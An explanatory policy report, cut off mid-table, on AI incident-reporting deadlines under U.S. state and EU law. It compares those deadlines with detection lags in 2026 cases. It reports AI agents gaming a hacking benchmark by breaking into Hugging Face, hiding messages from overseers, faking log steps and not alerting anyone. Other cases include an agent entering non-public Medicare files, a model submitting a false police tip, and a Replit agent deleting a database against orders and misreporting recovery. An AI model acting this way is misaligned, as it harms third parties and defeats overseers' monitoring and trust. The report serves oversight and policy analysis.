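# AI incident reporting deadlines and the speed of AI harms

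## What the reporting laws require

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public body after one of its AI systems has caused serious harm or behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. In September 2025, California enacted the first American law to require such reports from companies that train the most powerful AI models. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and the European Union has separate rules. All of them set deadlines, which range from 24 hours to 15 days.

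AI can cause harm faster than the laws require developers to report it. An AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out a chain of actions without a person approving each one), an attacker with AI tools, or a faulty update to a widely used model can do its damage in minutes, hours or days. A developer can therefore meet its deadline and still report to the authorities after the damage is done. How much that matters depends on what the laws require and what officials could do with an earlier report.

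The detection lag is the period after an incident begins when nobody at the developer knows about it, or somebody has seen odd activity without connecting it to the company's own model. The trigger is the event, such as the discovery of the incident, that starts the reporting window, the fixed time in which the developer must report. Containment is the point at which the incident stops causing new harm, and it can fall before the trigger or long after the report. With a detection lag of ten days and a reporting window of 72 hours, the public body that gets the report (the recipient) may first hear of the incident thirteen days after it began.

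Reports also differ in how much they contain. A preliminary notice is a short first report that the developer sends before establishing the facts and may correct later. A complete report gives the cause, extent, damage and remedy. Some laws require a preliminary notice followed by a complete report. This is called staged reporting and is common in cybersecurity and finance. The state laws mostly don't cover near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not.

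### The windows

| Law | Who must report | Reporting window | Recipient | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| | | 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
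| | | 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | Probably 1 January 2027; accounts conflict |
| | | 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | |
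| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with the other high-risk duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the fixed windows apply to signatories of the Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 (Article 55) |

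California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Its main rule is that a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both developers and members of the public can submit reports through the office's online portal (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

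Reports under the 24-hour rule go to a different recipient. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an authority suited to the nature of the incident, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The statute names no single agency, so the developer has to identify the right one within a day. The statute also makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, but doesn't specify whether a developer that has alerted the police must also report to the Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's law, the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which draws on the state's official page.

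New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The report goes to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the state's financial regulator. On 10 November 2026, New York opened the portal in which large developers must register before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

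Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. They must file with both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

The start date of the Illinois duty is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the core duties, including incident reports, from 1 January 2028, whereas The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae both put the law's start at the beginning of 2027. The enrolled bill applies the 2028 date to safety frameworks and independent audits. It gives no start date for incident reports and has no clause on when it takes effect, so the reporting duty should begin with the Act as a whole, which favours 2027. However, Illinois officials need not publish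 their first annual summary of incidents until 1 January 2029, which would fit a 2028 start better.

### Who reports, and what goes into the report

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Large developers have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must file these summaries whether or not anything has gone wrong.

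The California and Illinois statutes require incident reports from frontier developers in general, not only large ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the New York law the same way, although some press accounts, including one in The Paypers, limit the duty to large developers. Penalties depend more on size. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same 72 hours to report, but the penalty clause sets no fine for missing the deadline.

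These provisions do not require reports from victims of an incident or from businesses that only use a frontier model, although anyone may submit one. The California and Illinois laws encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold.

The reports can be brief. Illinois requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. California's reporting form also requires the developer to say whether the incident arose from its internal use of a model, and IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists the same four items for New York. The lists do not include the incident's cause, an estimate of damage or a plan for repair. A developer that learns more after filing in California or Illinois "may" submit an amended report, but neither statute requires one by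 a set date. A developer can therefore satisfy either law with something close to a preliminary notice, which is due within 15 days in California.

California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting 1 January 2027, California's office must publish an annual summary of anonymized and aggregated information. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes a similar yearly report from DIGIT.

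### The missing federal duty

No U.S. federal statute appears to impose a comparable reporting duty on frontier developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes an administration that wants to deregulate nationally and to preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal ones.

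California and Illinois have nonetheless prepared for a federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the substitute can then meet the state's reporting requirements by doing so. Illinois has a similar provision but also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. Neither state requires that reports made under the federal rule also go to the state, so state officials could receive fewer reports if the federal government adopted such a rule.

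### The European windows

The EU's AI Act has two reporting regimes, which cover different companies. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The 15-day limit drops to ten days when a person has died, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

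These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so its reporting deadlines should have little practical effect before those dates.

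Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply, does set deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The American state laws have no equivalent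 to this staged reporting.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A deadline applies only to events that the law makes reportable, and the American definition is narrow. California and Illinois use the same four categories:

1. Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), if somebody dies or is injured as a result.
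2. Harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become reality.
3. Loss of control over a frontier model, if that kills or injures somebody.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done at least one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder,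 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property, so damage to data could count, but Illinois excludes a fall in the value of shares. Harm does not count if the model only repeated information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

New York uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But according to the law firm Wiley's summary in Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York counts a model's evasion of control towards catastrophic risk only if it happens in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased risk.

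California's injury and damage conditions exclude many incidents. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not by itself a critical safety incident in California, whereas a signatory of the European Code would have five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. If an agent escapes its developer's control and does $200 million of damage to other companies' computers without injuring anyone, the damage is well below the $1 billion threshold. On the natural reading, the developer then has to report only if the agent also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes. The cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight, so it excludes those that a criminal directs step by step. A faulty update that gives millions of users bad answers for a weekend would normally fit none of the categories.

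Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so it comes closest to covering near misses. It also leaves the most to the developer's judgement. Staff have to decide whether the model was deceiving them or malfunctioning, and then whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The second decision may take longer than noticing the behaviour.

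## When a reporting deadline begins to run

Time can pass before a developer detects an incident, before it concludes that the law makes the incident reportable, before it sends the report, and before the recipient acts on the report, perhaps by taking a system offline. A complaint about slow reporting may refer to any of these delays, but a reporting window limits only the time between the trigger and the report. California and New York set no limit on how long an incident may go undetected. Both require the state office to review developers' reports, but neither sets a deadline for the review.

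A developer can report an incident three days or six months after it begins and still meet a 72-hour deadline. The timing depends on when somebody notices the incident and how the statute defines the start of the 72 hours.

### The wording of each trigger

California's law gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", in Counsel Stack's copy of the text. It isn't clear what the developer has to discover. "Critical safety incident" is a defined term, so on a narrow reading the 15 days start only when staff know the facts that make the event meet the definition, for instance that somebody died. On a broader reading, they start once staff know about the event, whether or not they think it meets the definition. The narrow reading is easier to defend, because the clause has no wording about suspicion or reasonable belief.

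Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour deadline runs from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The facts nearly always come before the determination. The earlier date should govern, because the reasonable-belief wording would have no effect if a developer could wait for a determination, although the "or" leaves room to argue otherwise. The reasonable-belief test depends on whether the facts the engineers had learned would support that belief, even if the engineers didn't hold it. The Act defines sixteen terms, but not "discover", "determination" or "reasonable belief", according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate.

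Both states start the 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury when the developer "discovers" the risk. Oddly, New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline starts on weaker evidence, when the developer has grounds to believe an incident has occurred.

The European rule for high-risk systems sets two time limits that start at different moments. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and "in any event" within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the 15 days can also start, "where applicable", when a deployer (a business or public body that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident.

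Law firms describe this rule differently. Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines start once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* counts the 15 days from awareness alone. The words "in any event" support Latham & Watkins' reading. However, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms (quoted in EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Article 73*). A provider that did not know its system was involved could therefore argue that it was aware of some harm but not yet of a serious incident.

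### An invented case

Suppose that an AI agent starts damaging another company's systems on day 1. The developer's logs show odd activity that day, but an engineer who reads them assumes the cause is a software bug. On day 6 the victim complains and gives times that match the logs. On day 9 the developer confirms that its agent caused the damage. In this example, the harm is serious enough to be reportable, nobody's life is in danger, and Europe's ordinary 15-day limit applies.

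| Law | Likely start of the window | Latest lawful report | On another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Day 9, when the developer confirms the link | Day 24 | Day 21, if the complaint already counts as discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Day 6, when the logs and the complaint together support a reasonable belief | Day 9 | Day 12, if only the determination on day 9 counts |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Day 6, when the provider becomes aware | Day 21 at the outside, and immediately once a link is likely | Day 24, if the 15 days wait for the confirmed link |

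California's likely deadline falls 15 days after New York's because its reporting window is 12 days longer and starts three days later. In Europe, a provider that waited until day 21 would probably still break the rule, because the matching times make a causal link likely on day 6 and the provider must report "immediately" from then.

The odd logs on day 1 probably don't start any deadline. If they had clearly shown an attack on a named company, New York's report could have been due on day 4, even though the engineer drew the wrong conclusion. If nobody had opened the logs, the developer could say it had not learned the facts. If a European deployer had noticed the damage on day 3, Article 73's 15-day period could have started then, bringing the deadline forward to day 18.

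For a frontier model, the Code of Practice may apply instead of Article 73, with a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. For some other harms under the Code, reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the deadline, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the same is true for a breach, suspicion on day 6 would give the developer until day 11 to report.

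If the victim complains on day 60 instead of day 6, and the developer confirms the link on day 63, the latest lawful reporting dates become day 78 in California, day 63 in New York and day 75 in Europe. A developer that reports on those dates complies with every law, but the authorities hear of the incident about two months later than in the earlier example.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent, which OpenAI was running internally, had the task of researching medical spending. It reached the files between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when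 it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the first access to the email, but the figure is 83 if both dates are Australian. Up to 54 of those 83 days passed before OpenAI knew of the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The exact split is uncertain because staff may have noticed the incident before 12 August.

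The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and OpenAI had told the agency there was no evidence of access to patient records.

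A 72-hour window starting on 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email, and a 15-day window would have required one by 27 August. Even with the 72-hour window, Australia might have waited eight weeks after the breach for a report. Under the American state laws, the report would have gone to a state office, not to Services Australia. California's statute does not list foreign governments among the bodies with which officials may share reports.

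### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was having the model make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

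According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, stopped the testing process responsible and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the submission and nine more to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have brought the notice forward by only six days. California's 15-day deadline would not have brought it forward at all, since Anthropic told the police within that time.

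Other cases also have long detection lags followed by fast responses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments over several weeks. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

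These cases probably overstate the typical lag. OpenAI found the Medicare incident while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, and such a search mostly finds incidents that staff had missed for a long time. If a developer notices an incident within an hour and nobody outside the company is affected, the public may never hear of it. Still, the lags of seven to ten weeks in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases are several times longer than the longest reporting window.

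### Incidents that never start the window

Neither case would have started a reporting deadline under California's law, even if the developer had noticed it immediately. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in these accounts suggests the kind of deception against the developer that the law makes reportable.

California officials took the same view of the far more serious Hugging Face attack. Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

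The statute supports that answer on injury and damage, but the deception category is harder to dismiss. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. Later in August, about two weeks after Snow spoke, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. One could therefore argue that the deception fell outside the exception. The statute also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which would still be open to dispute.

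The critics mostly argue that the law is too narrow, not that the office misread it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if the governor had not vetoed it in 2024. He had told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and to duties to prevent such incidents. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

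Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027. Until then, the public can't tell whether developers have had no reportable incidents or have had some and failed to report them.

Developers also apply their own thresholds for reporting. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, company officials knew but did not disclose it, and OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI had decided that the event did not need a report.

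In September OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets targets for publishing such cases. The targets are six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare case involved a third party, so the policy would probably have set no date for publishing it.

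In October 2026, three federal agencies set a much lower threshold in voluntary guidance on responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The Hugging Face attack would easily fit this definition.

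Separately, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials also said companies must now notify affected parties. Officials announced these requirements without an act of Congress, and "immediate" disclosure still needs a starting point. Anthropic told the White House on 9 October about incidents it had discovered in late September.

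### Whether the trigger rewards not looking

If a deadline starts to run only when the developer learns of an incident, a developer that monitors its agents less will have fewer deadlines to meet. A company that examines every agent run will find incidents, each of which may bring a deadline, a report to the state and a possible fine, while a company that stores the records without reading them has no deadline until somebody complains. Candid reports also create a legal risk, Hoefer points out, because they can show when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew at the time, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher.

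New York's "reasonable belief" standard removes only part of this incentive. It prevents a developer that already has evidence of an incident from delaying the deadline by postponing a formal determination, but it doesn't cover a developer that has avoided learning the facts. A trigger based on what the developer knew *or should have known* would cover both, but neither state's reporting clause uses one. Even that trigger would leave room for dispute over how much monitoring is reasonable.

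A duty to monitor deals with the problem more directly, and New York has a partial one. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must comply with it. If they don't, the Attorney General can seek penalties on the same scale as in Illinois. The duty is weak because each developer writes its own framework. A company that promises to review a small sample of its logs meets its obligation by reviewing that sample. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't have to publish a framework.

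OpenAI and Anthropic both searched old records in 2026 and disclosed what they found, although no American reporting deadline required this, so their behaviour doesn't fit the simple version of the argument. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. Developers have their own reasons to look for incidents, because victims keep logs too and it is worse for a developer if outsiders reveal an incident first. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly.

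But this pressure became strong only after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but the outside investigators' review covered only 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident. Calvin said it was an "open question" what OpenAI knew and when. Representative Greg Casar has pressed Anthropic on the same point. In his office's *Anthropic follow up letter*, he again asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments in which the company's models had broken into outside systems, and who was responsible for reviewing them, which Anthropic had not answered. Collecting logs does little to shorten a detection lag if nobody has to review them.

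In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, described these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

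The request covers the period in which the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents went unnoticed or unexplained. It would also weaken the incentive not to look, since a developer that failed to monitor would break the law whether or not it found an incident. It would not cover the Philadelphia tip, because the model filled in a public form there and bypassed no security controls. More importantly, the quoted proposal concerns what developers must watch for, not what they must report. If California added the monitoring duty but kept its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face within minutes and still have no duty to report it under the state's current reading of SB 53.

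## How fast autonomous agents cause harm

An autonomous agent runs commands, visits websites and calls other software without a person approving each action, so it can keep causing harm until somebody notices and stops it. Noticing the harm takes longer when there are many actions to check and the harmful ones look like the rest.

The best measurements come from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the company's forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The average is just under three actions a minute, which isn't superhuman, but the agents kept it up for four and a half days, including nights and the weekend. On the busiest day they exceeded five a minute. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours, or more than 18 working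 days, to check them all.

Many copies of an agent can also run at once. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Agents that can communicate can quickly share what they discover. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, credentials from Hugging Face's systems were on the message board on 11 July, 26 minutes after an agent first obtained internal data.

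Harmful actions can also look like ordinary work. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, so its staff expected some hacking. The false tip in Philadelphia and the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed would have looked like a person filling in a form. A supervisor has to know the agent's task to see that such an action is wrong.

Supervisors can't count on the agents to report one another either. Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

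### The Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI and Hugging Face believe the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. On either account, the agents were trying to score better on the test and attacked a company that had no part in running it.

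| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent leaves the first known message for other agents in an internal software store. |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. Around this time an internal team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
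| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads responders to find that agents have taken over the store. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model carried it out. |
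| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are breaking into its own cloud systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. |

The attack sped up once the agents had a way in. They obtained the first internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that run as a unit). They eventually ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

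The agents did less lasting damage than that access would suggest. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. They also read operational records of search queries. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack also took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with catching the intrusion. The company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

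Its staff then cut the agents' network access. The last logged action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data. The attack had slowed by then, from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face might have faced a larger attack on Monday if those runs had continued.

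Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. This delayed the investigation until the company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. It then finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned activity inside its own network, and none revealed that its agents were attacking someone else.

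The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and concerned a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems. While responders investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and access keys) and gained full control of a server. One agent solved its test task at 17:34. Responders began stopping the test runs three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert. The agents had done most of the damage by then, even though the alert had worked and responders were on duty.

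The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. The two companies compared further evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this connection nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended.

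If the attack had been reportable under New York's rules, the 72 hours would probably have started on 20 July and ended on 23 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it would have met even that deadline. Under a strict reading, the 72 hours could have started with the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI says that nothing connected the activity to Hugging Face at the time.

OpenAI had been slower to act on earlier evidence. Fifty-five days passed between 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the software store, and 20 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

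### What outsiders could verify

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are estimates.

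OpenAI restricted the inquiry's dates and scope, could redact non-public information, and let METR quote at most thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

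These limits matter less for the events of 9 to 13 July, which two companies and an outside team have studied. One of the companies, Hugging Face, reconstructed the attack from its own logs and from records it recovered from the agents. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May or of its detection work on 19 and 20 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, for those parts of the timeline.

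The agents' own records aren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had successfully faked steps in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, though METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Faked records probably didn't delay OpenAI's discovery much, because it found the agents through security alerts rather than by reading their transcripts.

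### Incidents at Anthropic and Replit

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations that went back to April. The earliest activity took place three to four months before this public disclosure. The detection lag was shorter if Anthropic knew before it disclosed.

Coding agents used at work can do damage much faster, because their users often give them permission to change live systems. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, posted on X about an agent from the coding platform Replit that had deleted his production database. He had told it to make no changes. The agent's later messages described the deletion as taking seconds and claimed that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin found that it could, so the loss was temporary. The estimate of seconds comes from the agent, which was wrong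 about the recovery, but it is plausible because deleting a database commonly takes a single command.

No reporting deadline could have helped Lemkin, because the deletion was over before anyone could have written a notice. Only a backup or a block on the command would have protected his data.

### How harm and detection compare

| Incident | How long the harm took | How long detection took | Who detected it | Who or what stopped it |
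|---|---|---|---|---|
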